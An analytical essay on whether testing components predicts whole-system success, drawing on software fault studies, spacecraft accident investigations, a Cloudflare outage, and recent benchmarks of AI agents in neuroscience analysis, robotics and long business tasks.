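The result on defects is weaker than it looks as evidence that tests of the parts are enough. For this comparison, Trautsch used 17 of the projects and about 627,000 artificial defects, which a program created by making small changes to working code. Such changes can imitate typing errors, but they can't easily imitate a missing feature or two teams interpreting a message differently, and the industrial surveys found many faults of those kinds. Trautsch also set a very strict threshold for significance because the analysis involved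 30 statistical tests, so with only 17 projects that varied widely, a real difference could have gone undetected.

The figures depended heavily on the definition of a unit test. Trautsch sorted the same tests by two official definitions and by the developers' own labels. Across the 17 projects, the share of detected defects that only integration tests had found was 90 percent under one official definition, 80 percent under the other and 38 percent under the developers' labels.

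Experts also disagree about how to classify individual tests. In *What Types of Automated Tests do Developers Write?* (Ivanković, Rimanić and colleagues, 2025), three Google developers, each with more than ten years' experience, tried to sort 100 sets of tests into types such as unit and integration tests. They gave up after less than a quarter because they hardly ever agreed. One thought an integration test had to check the communication between units, while another counted any test that ran several units. The difference between the 49 percent in one survey and the 20 percent in another may therefore be due to the definitions used as much as to the systems studied.

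### Faults that vanish before the output

All these surveys start from faults that somebody noticed. Other faults produce a wrong intermediate result that later steps happen to correct. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) calls this *failed error propagation*. A simplified version of its example is a program that should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4, but mistakenly multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2.

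| Input | Correct first step | Faulty first step | Correct remainder | Faulty remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

With an input of 5, the first step gives the wrong answer, but the program as a whole gives the right one because division discards information, in this case the error. A test of the first step would fail even though a test of only the output would pass.

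Earlier studies had found that between 7 and 78 percent of errors disappeared in this way, but most of them used artificial faults. Jahangirova and colleagues took 386 real bugs from six Java projects and compared each faulty program with its repaired version. They first ran the faulty units alone, 258,372 times. The bug changed something visible outside the unit in 54 percent of the runs and had no effect even inside the unit in the rest, so there was no error that could disappear. Real bugs were often easy to trace to the unit's result, for example because the mistake was in the statement that returned it.

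The results were different for the only project that was a complete program, a tool that compresses JavaScript files, which the researchers could run from start to finish. They ran it on real files and recorded 528 runs that executed a faulty piece of code. The bug changed the output in 80 percent of these runs, caused an error that never reached the output in 11 percent, and had no effect in the rest.

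The 11 percent is a shaky estimate of how often this happens in general. It comes from 60 runs involving only 4 bugs, and one bug accounts for 41 of those runs. Weighting all 22 bugs equally gives an average rate of about 6 percent. All 22 changed the output in at least one run, so none was harmless for every file.

A larger number of bugs did no damage because they were never triggered. The researchers had 132 bugs for this program, and their thousands of ordinary files triggered only 22 of them. The other 110 were real defects that a direct test of the right unit could have exposed. This matches Cheung's observation about programs with known errors.

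Both results weaken the inference from failure. Faulty parts may also do less harm than these figures suggest, because Jahangirova and colleagues counted any change in the output as a visible error. A compressed file that is slightly too long differs from the correct one but may still meet its user's needs.

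## Accident investigations: sound parts in failed systems

An accident investigation examines a single failure in more detail than a fault survey gives to each of its many defects. A board of engineers may spend months on the failure, and can often establish which tests each part had passed and which combined test nobody had run. Some of the best-documented cases involve spacecraft, because most fly only once and the mission itself may be the first full test.

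### Component failure and component interaction

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, distinguishes two kinds of accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In a *component failure accident*, a part stops doing what its designers specified, as when a tyre bursts. In a *component interaction accident*, every part may do what its designers specified, but the parts combine to cause harm.

Component failures and bad interactions call for different remedies. Stronger parts and backups protect against component failure but do little against a bad interaction, since a part that does the wrong thing will still do it when made more reliable. Likewise, tests of single parts can show that a part doesn't meet its requirements, but not that the requirements left something out.

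### Ariane 5: an old part in a faster rocket

On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up a little over 30 seconds after lift-off. The inquiry board explained why in ESA's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby. They measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and a main computer used the measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The units' design and nearly all their software came from Ariane 4, where they had worked well. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature that let controllers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Controllers had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software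 that worked.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds into the flight, a value that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit number format to which the software was converting it. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They had reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

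The standby unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart. The backup gave no protection because it ran the same software on nearly the same data. The designers had planned only for random hardware faults, after which shutting down would have been reasonable. Here, the shutdowns disabled what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment."

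The supplier had tested the guidance unit alone under harsher physical conditions than engineers expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of its specification. Engineers then ran many simulated flights of the complete control system with much of the real equipment connected, but with software models in place of the two guidance units. They had planned to connect the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units had already passed qualification tests on their own and partly for technical reasons. For example, the artificial test signals could not match the precision of real measurements, and only a model could simulate a unit breaking down.

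The board accepted that these reasons were technically valid, but thought it would have been better to give up some precision and find out whether the whole system worked. Its claim that a realistic test would have exposed the fault is well supported, because the guidance software failed in the same way when investigators ran it in a simulation with the actual flight path.

The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and running complete simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. It also called for flight paths in the specifications and a declaration of each critical device's operating limits. This declaration resembles the data sheet that Hamlet and colleagues later proposed for software components.

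### Mars Climate Orbiter: pounds and newtons

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to Mars when it arrived on 23 September 1999. The cause was a well-known interface fault, which NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes in detail.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly, so the navigators had to include it in their calculations. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software treated the figures as newton-seconds, the unit required by the interface specification. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators accounted for less than a quarter of each push.

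The firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the spacecraft's only solar panel was on one side and sunlight pressed on it unevenly. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel the effect, but later dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. In the final week, their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before the engine fired to put the spacecraft into orbit, the estimate was as low as 110. The true altitude was about 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not survive below 80.

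The investigators found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground program end to end, and that engineers had checked its interfaces incompletely or too loosely. The spacecraft did its own version of the calculation correctly, in metric units. The navigators might have found the error by comparing the spacecraft's results with the tracking data, but they did not learn until long after launch that it was sending the results to Earth.

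The flight itself tested the parts together and produced warnings. Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the ground program's files for the first four months. Within a week of first using them in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that the files understated the thrusters' pushes. But the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and tracking could directly measure movement only along that line. The navigators also relied on email instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The team discussed a final course correction shortly before arrival but had not prepared for one.

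The board recommended checking units throughout the next mission, Mars Polar Lander, and auditing all data that passed between the two organisations running it. It also advised comparing the navigators' results with results from other methods.

Despite its fame, this case is an imperfect example of Leveson's second category. The ground program was a faulty part because it violated its own written specification, and a unit test based on that specification could have caught the error. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Weiler, then NASA's head of space science, blamed the error itself less than the failure of the agency's checks to catch it.

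### Mars Polar Lander: a jolt that looked like a landing

Ten weeks later, on 3 December 1999, Mars Polar Lander went silent as planned before entering the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs the probable sequence:

1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its legs. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the surface, and in tests the jolt of unfolding typically triggered it for 5 to 33 milliseconds (thousandths of a second).
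2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If one sensor gave two positive readings in a row, the software recorded a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It first checked for sensors that were stuck on, but the jolt was long over and they all looked healthy.
4. The false touchdown was still in memory, so the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, compared with the planned 2.5.

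Whether a false signal did harm depended on its length. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds would never cover two readings, one of 16 milliseconds would do so about 60 percent of the time, depending on when it began, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Engineers later tested the legs of a similar lander twice in Mars-like cold, and each time at least one of the three legs gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more.

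Engineers had tested the parts, and a test of the legs in June 1997 had even shown the signal, but nobody recognised its importance. The engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from a review of the touchdown software two weeks later. JPL's board explains that the system requirements barred the software from using sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but the software requirements omitted this rule. The unit tests checked only the software requirements, so they didn't cover it. The software also passed a test with a sensor stuck permanently on, which gave the engineers some false confidence.

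Engineers ran the combined test in June 1998. They unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft while the touchdown software was running, and the software registered nothing. It also registered nothing when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and this led to the discovery that the sensors were wired incorrectly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and the software detected a touchdown. They did not unfold the legs again. The board thought that repeating this test might have revealed the problem.

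Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. Engineers discovered the flaw only after the loss, during work on the similar lander. A test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down prematurely. Adding one line of code to clear the stored signal fixed the flaw.

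The board had "little doubt" about the cause, but the evidence was indirect because the project, to save money, had not equipped the lander to send data during its descent. The board also could not exclude six other plausible causes. Its recommendations included "test as you fly, and fly as you test", meaning that tests should match real operation as closely as possible. It also recommended repeating any test that had a wiring or configuration error, and including the people responsible for the hardware in software reviews.

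Leveson cites the lander as an example of an interaction accident. The legs' brief signal was normal, and the software interpreted it the way its designers had been led to expect.

### Cloudflare: a permission that lengthened a file

On 18 November 2025, many websites stopped working because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries a large share of web traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published the company's explanation the same day.

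Cloudflare used a file of about 60 characteristics, or features, to help tell human visitors from automated ones. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and the company's machines around the world loaded it. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions to improve security, which gave the query access to a second copy of certain records. The query did not specify which copy to use, so it returned both, and the file more than doubled in size.

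The program that loaded the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features, which was ample for a list of 60. The longer file exceeded that limit and crashed the program. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and for a while the system alternated between working and failing. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

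Each decision was defensible on its own. The new permissions were an improvement, the query had worked while only one copy was visible to it, and memory limits are ordinary practice. Crashing on an oversized file was the weakest part of the design, much like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5. The company said it would check its own files as strictly as customers' files and add ways to switch features off quickly. Prince's account focuses on the faults and doesn't describe any earlier testing, so it is better evidence of how the parts interacted than of why tests missed the problem.

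### Starliner: a mission tested in pieces

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, in December 2019, was uncrewed and failed to reach its planned orbit or the station. NASA explained in March 2020 that Starliner had set its clock from its rocket too early, before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time for launch. The clock was wrong by about 11 hours, so after separating from the rocket, Starliner followed the schedule for a different stage of the mission and did not perform the right manoeuvres.

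Boeing had divided its tests into small segments and had not simulated the entire journey from launch to docking, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. A test that starts after the capsule has separated needs a starting time, and if the tester enters the correct one, the clock error cannot appear.

The clock error led Boeing and NASA to examine the rest of the software during the flight, and they found another mistake. Starliner discards its service module, which carries its main engines, before returning to Earth. The mistake would have caused the discarded module to collide with the capsule, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). The team sent a correction from the ground, and the capsule landed safely. They might not have checked the rest of the software if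 the clock had been right. Radio interference had also interrupted the controllers' commands to the spacecraft.

The investigators eventually made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. They called for an end-to-end test before every flight, with as much flight hardware as possible, and for *emulators*, devices that imitate missing equipment, to be close enough to the real thing to reveal faults. NASA reported that Boeing then retested the software to prepare for a rehearsal of the whole mission.

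This didn't prevent trouble on the first flight with astronauts, in June 2024. Starliner lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station, and NASA later brought it home without its crew. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing, poor leadership and a damaged working culture. Engineers were still looking for the technical root cause when NASA released the findings.

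Even before Starliner's 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, according to The Space Review. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* quotes the investigators' view that weak systems engineering and poor supervision of subcontractors had left gaps in hardware qualification. A software rehearsal would not necessarily reveal that a thruster overheats. Engineers have to test the thruster itself in realistic conditions to find that out, so Starliner needed better part tests as well as a better test of the whole.

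### Sorting the cases

| Case | What went wrong between the parts | Why tests missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane 5 | Changed operating conditions: a faster rocket | No unit test with the new flight path, and models replaced the guidance units |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Mismatched assumptions about units | Apparently no end-to-end test of the ground program |
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Side effect of unfolding the legs | Miswired sensors, and nobody repeated the test |
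| Starliner, 2019 | Mismatched assumptions about when the rocket's clock was right | Tests covered the mission in segments |
| Cloudflare | Side effect of changing permissions | Not described |

Substituting for a real part belongs in the last column because it hides a fault without causing one. In all three cases, the test left out the input that would have exposed the fault. On Ariane 5, the substitute was deliberate. On Mars Polar Lander, the miswired sensors acted as an accidental one, always indicating no contact. On Starliner, a correct starting time supplied by the testers could by itself hide the clock error.

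The parts were "sound" only in that they had passed their tests. Mars Polar Lander comes closest to Leveson's interaction accident, and Ariane 5 is also close if a sound part is one that meets its specification. Mars Climate Orbiter and Starliner both had ordinary programming errors. Those faults could have been found without the combined test, which was a second chance to catch them.

### The first Saturn V

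Despite these cases, complex systems can work the first time their parts are used together. A strong example is the Saturn V, the rocket that later took astronauts to the Moon. Engineers had expected to test it in steps, flying the first stage with dummy upper stages and adding a live stage once the previous ones had worked. In 1963 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, told them to fly everything live from the start, a policy known as *all-up testing*.

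The rocket first flew on 9 November 1967. Its two lower stages had never flown before, and the third had flown only on a smaller rocket. All three worked, the third stage restarted in space as planned, and the unoccupied Apollo capsule returned safely.

However, NASA had already done combined testing on the ground. Engineers had fired the stages, shaken a full-size test version of the assembled rocket in a tower, and rehearsed the countdown at length. All-up testing skipped the partial flights and moved the end-to-end test earlier. The flight therefore shows that parts can work together the first time they fly together, but it doesn't show that testing them separately was enough.

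The second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, went less well. The rocket vibrated lengthwise, two of the second stage's five engines stopped early, and the third stage failed to restart. One engine stopped because a fuel line broke. Engineers later found that in ground tests, air had frozen or liquefied on such lines and damped their vibration. There was no air in space to do this. The other engine was healthy, but crossed wiring sent it a shutdown command meant for the failed one. One successful flight had not shown that the rocket was reliable, though NASA understood the problems well enough to put astronauts on the next Saturn V that December.

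First flights of new rockets are the closest thing we have to a record of how often complex systems pass their first full operational test. Of the six main versions of Ariane, four (Ariane 1, 3, 4 and 6) reached orbit on their first flight, and Ariane 2 and 5 did not. Ariane 6 reached orbit in 2024, but its upper stage failed to complete a final manoeuvre. Four successes in six flights are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 30 to 90 percent, and the flights are not independent trials, because later versions inherited parts and experience from earlier ones. The two failures had different causes. Ariane 2's third-stage engine did not ignite, while the guidance error destroyed Ariane 5 with its engines working normally.

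### Why accident reports give no failure rate

Inquiry boards meet because something has gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 projects skip a combined test and 50 of them fail as a result. Skipping the test did not cause a failure in the other 95 percent, but the boards investigate only the 50. Anyone who reads only their reports will find a skipped test behind every failure and may conclude that skipping it usually causes one.

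Ariane 4 carried the same unprotected conversion but flew without this failure because its flight path kept the value within limits. If Europe had never built a faster rocket, no inquiry would have described the fault. The Ariane 5 board also noted that reviews in a programme of this size catch thousands of problems and potential failures, but the accident report is about the one they missed.

The missed test looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Mars Polar Lander's board listed functions that a careful project would have verified before flight, and judged the checks inadequate for 14 of the 44 it rated. An engineer with the same list before launch would have seen 14 gaps, with no certain way to know which mattered most. After the loss, investigators also found an error that could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup receiver, but it probably played no part in the accident.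 The board warned against rejecting all of the project's cost-saving methods just because the mission had failed.

Studying successes alongside failures reduces the selection problem. The *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) covers six NASA missions, three successful and three lost. According to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, the reviewers found that two of the successful missions had experienced managers, adequate margins and acceptable risks. Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander had inexperienced managers, inadequate margins and excessive risks, and their joint budget was about 30 percent too small. The third success, Deep Space 1, also started with an inexperienced manager and thin margins, but NASA gave the manager senior help, reduced the mission's goals and delayed the launch.

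This comparison is still weak evidence about testing. The reviewers already knew which missions had failed when they judged the margins. Money, experience and testing also varied together across the missions. Two of the three losses came from one underfunded project, and the third mission, a pair of probes, travelled to Mars on the same spacecraft as the lander. To estimate how often sound parts fail when combined, researchers would need the results of every part test and the first full test for a set of systems chosen before anyone knew those results.

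## Experiments that test the same AI system on the parts and the whole

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when they test an AI model. They can start a fresh copy of the same model for every test, so it can't learn from one test and do better on the next, as a person would. They can also choose the systems and the tests before anyone knows the results. The tasks in the following experiments are all harmless, and most of the results date from 2026. The results apply only to the models named, and newer models may do better.

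Press and colleagues did an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They measured how often a language model could answer every sub-question of a question but not the question itself, and called this the *compositionality gap*. For example, a model might know what year a bridge opened and who was mayor that year, yet be unable to say who was mayor when the bridge opened. Like Heffernan and Koedinger's test of algebra pupils, this measure counts a failure only when all the parts succeeded, so it leaves out failures that come from a missing fact. According to Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on AI agents, making models larger was not enough to close the gap. (An *agent* is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself.)

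### Seven stages of a neuroscience analysis

The most detailed recent comparison is Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, from June. The data are videos of fruit flies in which researchers have used light to change the activity of certain neurons. The scientific question is whether this changes how the flies walk. Scientists answer it in seven stages, each of which can take them hours to months to program:

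1. Body tracking follows each fly through the video.
2. Registration converts the positions to a common set of coordinates.
3. Keypoint tracking locates 21 points on each fly's body.
4. Feature computation turns the tracks into measurements of behaviour.
5. Walking classification picks out the frames in which a fly is walking forward.
6. Gait segmentation marks when each leg is on the ground and when it is in the air.
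7. Statistical comparison tests whether the time a leg spends on the ground differs between ten genetic lines of flies and a control group.

Horstmann and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in its own company's coding program (Claude Code and Codex). Each agent attempted each of the seven stages separately, three times per stage. It then attempted the complete analysis three times with instructions for every stage, and three times with only the raw data and a description of the goal.

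When given one stage at a time, both agents reliably solved feature computation and passed most trials of registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification. Both failed every trial of body tracking and gait segmentation. Claude Code passed the final stage, statistical comparison, all three times, and Codex passed it once.

Neither agent got the right final answer in any of the 12 complete runs, and together these runs found only 1 of 48 significant effects. The product rule predicts this result, because both agents scored zero on body tracking alone, which makes the product zero. Their failure on the whole task is therefore no evidence of a composition gap.

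Better evidence comes from the stages that the agents could do alone. Horstmann and colleagues scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification so that errors from earlier stages could not lower the scores, for example by running the agent's program on new data. All six scores (three stages for each of two agents) were still lower in the complete analysis. Three of the drops were tiny, but Claude Code's score for keypoint tracking fell from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25, where 1 is a pass.

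No single comparison of three trials with three others is convincing. If three out of six trials pass, chance alone will put all three passes in the stage-alone group one time in 20. But the agents' work also changed, which makes a real decline more likely. In the complete analysis, nearly half of the files for keypoint tracking and walking classification broke the required format, so nobody could score them, although the agents had the same format instructions in both settings. Claude Code also trained its keypoint programs for less time in the complete analysis, and Codex stopped training on altered copies of its images, which it had done in every trial of that stage alone.

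These are composition failures in the strict sense, because the agents did a part worse when they also had to do the rest of the job.

### What inserting correct inputs shows

A bad result at the end of a sequence has two possible sources. The last stage may have received bad inputs, or the agent may have done the last stage badly. To separate them, an experimenter can keep the program that the agent wrote for that stage during the complete analysis, and run it again on correct inputs. Horstmann and colleagues did this at two points:

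| How the agent did the statistical comparison | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| In the complete analysis | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Same, with correct body tracking inserted | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Same, with correct inputs from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |

If *A* is the score alone, *B* the score in the last row and *C* the score in the complete analysis, the total loss splits into two pieces:

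*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

The first piece, *A* − *B*, is how much worse the agent did the final stage when it was part of the larger job. The second, *B* − *C*, is the loss from earlier stages. For Claude Code the pieces are 0.07 and 0.47, so nearly all of the loss came from earlier stages. For Codex they are −0.10 and 0.53. The negative figure would mean that Codex did the final stage better as part of the larger job, but with three trials it is within the noise.

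However, the final stage received bad inputs partly because the agents had done some earlier stages worse than they did them alone. A failure to combine at stage three can therefore look like an inherited error at stage seven. To identify the causes of all of the loss, an experimenter would have to make the same comparison at every stage.

Tracking errors may still have mattered, even though correct body tracking barely helped in the third row. Gait segmentation comes between tracking and the final test, and both agents had failed it even when tested on it alone. Correcting one step does not improve the final result if a later step still fails.

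### Robot skills that needed a prepared start

In the neuroscience study, the agents wrote new programs for each run. A stronger test would keep the part the same and change only what it receives. Rui, Zuo and colleagues did this with a simulated household robot in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (July 2026). The robot's skills, such as moving to an object or picking it up, were all trained versions of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

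Rui and colleagues tested each skill alone by restoring a moment from a recorded demonstration just before a human operator had used that skill. From these starting points, the robot picked up the object in 28 of 29 tests, opened the door in 7 of 7 and moved to the right place in 27 of 35. Across all the skills, it succeeded in 90 of 104 tests, or 87 percent.

They then had an AI agent attempt ten household tasks, three times each, by calling the same skills in sequence. Each skill had to start from wherever the previous one had left the robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash used camera images to classify each step as a success or failure, and the agent could retry or change its plan. On average, the robot completed 19.5 percent of the steps. The average was 50 percent for turning on a radio, which takes 4 steps, and zero for hiding Easter eggs, which takes 12.

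Some of this happens because errors accumulate from step to step. If each step succeeded 87 percent of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 45 percent of the steps on these ten tasks. The real robot could retry, so it should have completed more than that, but it completed less than half as many.

A typical problem was that the robot moved towards an object and stopped where it could see the object but not reach it. The movement had apparently worked, but the robot had never practised picking things up from that distance. This breaks the first condition from software theory, that a part should be tested on the same kind of inputs it receives in the whole. When Rui and colleagues changed only the check, so that the robot had to be within arm's reach before going on, it made 25 more attempts at moving into position and completed one of the ten tasks instead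 of none.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the samples are small and the two settings were scored differently. For the separate skills, an AI model judged success and people reviewed its decisions. For the complete tasks, one person watched the videos and gave credit only for steps in a reference plan, so a robot that used another good method would have scored too low. The evidence that a shortfall exists is stronger, because the skills were identical in both settings and the prepared starts came from the same household tasks.

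### Reasoning and action together

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten tasks mainly require remembering and reasoning, ten mainly require precise or well-timed movement, and ten require both. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 52.7 percent of reasoning episodes and 39.0 percent of action episodes. For the combined episodes, the predicted success rate under the product rule is 0.527 × 0.390 = 20.5 percent. The system succeeded in 36 of 300, or 12.0 percent, a gap of minus 8.5 points.

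With 300 episodes, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the prediction assumes that a combined task contains exactly two parts, and repeating the calculation at each level of difficulty suggests that this is wrong:

| Difficulty | Reasoning | Action | Predicted for both | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 64% | 44% | 28% | 26% |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| Hard | 44% | 34% | 15% | 3% |

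At the easy level, there is almost no gap between predicted and observed success. The harder combined tasks contain more operations, such as more orders to fill or more blocks to place. If a hard task needed two successes of each kind instead of one, the product rule would predict 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 percent, close to the 3 percent observed. Much of the apparent gap could therefore come from the added chance of failure at steps the prediction left out.

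Huang and colleagues warn against blaming the low score on composition alone, because the combined tasks are also different and longer. For each failed episode, they also looked for the first error from which the robot did not recover. For GPT-6 Astra, across all 30 tasks, 55 percent of these errors were in movement, 30 percent in perception or reasoning, and only 7 percent in using the result of one action to choose the next. The 7 percent figure somewhat understates composition errors, because a robot that drops the first object never gets far enough to make one.

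Some errors were clearly failures to combine steps. In 271 of 300 cooking episodes, InternW0, a robot-control model that Huang and colleagues had trained on demonstrations, carried out a necessary step too early by switching on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot.

### Wholes that beat one of their parts

In one of the combined tasks, the robot has to remember food orders and pick the right items off a moving conveyor. GPT-6 Astra completed this task in 18 of 30 episodes (60 percent). When the skills were tested separately, it completed only 13 of 30 episodes (43 percent) on remembering meal orders and 77 percent on picking things off a conveyor. The product rule would therefore predict 33 percent for the combined task.

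If the memory test measured exactly the step that the combined task needs, the true success rate on the combined task could not be higher than on the memory test. Chance could explain a difference of five episodes in 30, but not the result for KinRT, another robot-control model, which completed the combined task in 24 of 300 episodes when its part scores predicted less than one success.

The likely reason is that the memory test was harder than the memory step in the combined task. Most of KinRT's successes on combined tasks came at the easy level, where there is only one order and so little to remember. An assessor who picks a test because its name matches a step may be testing a harder version of that step.

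A part test can also allow fewer steps than a whole-task test. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents in simulated houses in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro successfully approached a visible object in 52.8 percent of 125 episodes, but it approached an object and then operated it in 62.4 percent of another 125. The tests of single abilities allowed 5 to 20 steps, and the combined tests allowed 25 to 40. A model that takes a longer route could therefore run out of steps in the first test and pass the second. The difference in success rates is small enough to be chance, but the step limits alone mean that failing the approach test doesn't prove the model can't approach objects.

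### From nearly finished to finished

A model can do most of a long task correctly and still produce nothing usable. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, and ran five models on each, for 5,250 runs. Each task has several local goals, such as reconciling one set of payments, and some goals depend on the results of others. A model succeeds at the whole task only if it meets every final requirement.

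Liu and colleagues measured a task's length by how much text a reference solution exchanged with its tools. Tasks in the shortest group went up to about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and those in the longest went up to about a million.

| Model | Whole tasks completed, shortest group | Whole tasks completed, longest group | Local goals completed, longest group |
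| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 34.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash completed fewer local goals than GPT-5.6 Sol on the longest tasks, but finished more whole tasks. Ranking the two models by local goals completed would therefore have put them in the wrong order for whole-task performance.

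Grok's successes were strongly clustered. If it had achieved each local goal independently 73.4 percent of the time, it would have finished 54 percent of tasks with two goals and about 5 percent of tasks with ten. It actually finished 52.4 percent of the longest tasks, which have far more than two goals. It must have completed nearly everything in some runs and little in others, so multiplying its average success rate on local goals would have greatly underestimated how often it finished whole tasks.

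Among runs that completed at least 80 percent of their local goals, the share that finished the whole task fell from 92.1 percent in the shortest group to 65.7 percent in the longest. Some of this apparent growth in the composition gap is arithmetic, because a run must complete every goal in a four-goal task to reach 80 percent but can leave eight undone in a forty-goal task. A 90 percent cut-off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the share still fell from 95.3 to 71.6 percent.

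The best evidence of a true gap comes from the simulated social media campaigns. There, a model could run a supplied script correctly and submit its exact output, and the next operation could still reject it. The script's calculation was correct, but the output did not meet the next operation's conditions, usually those on the source of the data or how much advertising an audience was already receiving. The rejection rate rose from 3.4 percent in the shortest tasks to 16.5 percent in the longest.

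Correcting errors has the opposite effect. When a check showed that a local goal had failed, the models fixed it within seven further attempts 88 percent of the time in the shortest tasks and 73 percent of the time in the longest. A prediction that counts every first error as final would therefore be too low for both the shortest and longest tasks, though less so for the longest.

### Steps that the part tests leave out

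The tester usually decides when a part test ends, so a test of one local goal would not measure whether a model keeps working. In a whole task, the model has to decide when to stop, and Liu and colleagues found that models often stopped too early. On the longest tasks, among failed runs in which the model submitted a final answer, 54 percent had completed less than a quarter of their goals with more than half of their allowed tool calls left. On the shortest tasks, the figure was 2.4 percent.

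Chen and colleagues tested the opposite problem, in which a model finishes a task but doesn't recognise that it has. They scored whether the model did the task and, separately, whether it then correctly reported the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B did the task about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 percent of episodes. But Doubao both did the task and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of episodes, compared with 17.4 percent for InternVL. Whether the report matters depends on the purpose. If the task is to turn on a lamp and the user is watching, the task is complete once the lamp is on.

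The model may also have to judge the quality of its own work. In the neuroscience study, the body-tracking task had no correct answers to compare against, so the agents had to devise their own checks. In six of the eight trials that Horstmann and colleagues examined, the agent submitted a version worse than its best one. Agents improved much more steadily on keypoint tracking, where they were given a score to aim for. A part test that includes such a score removes the need for the model to judge its own work.

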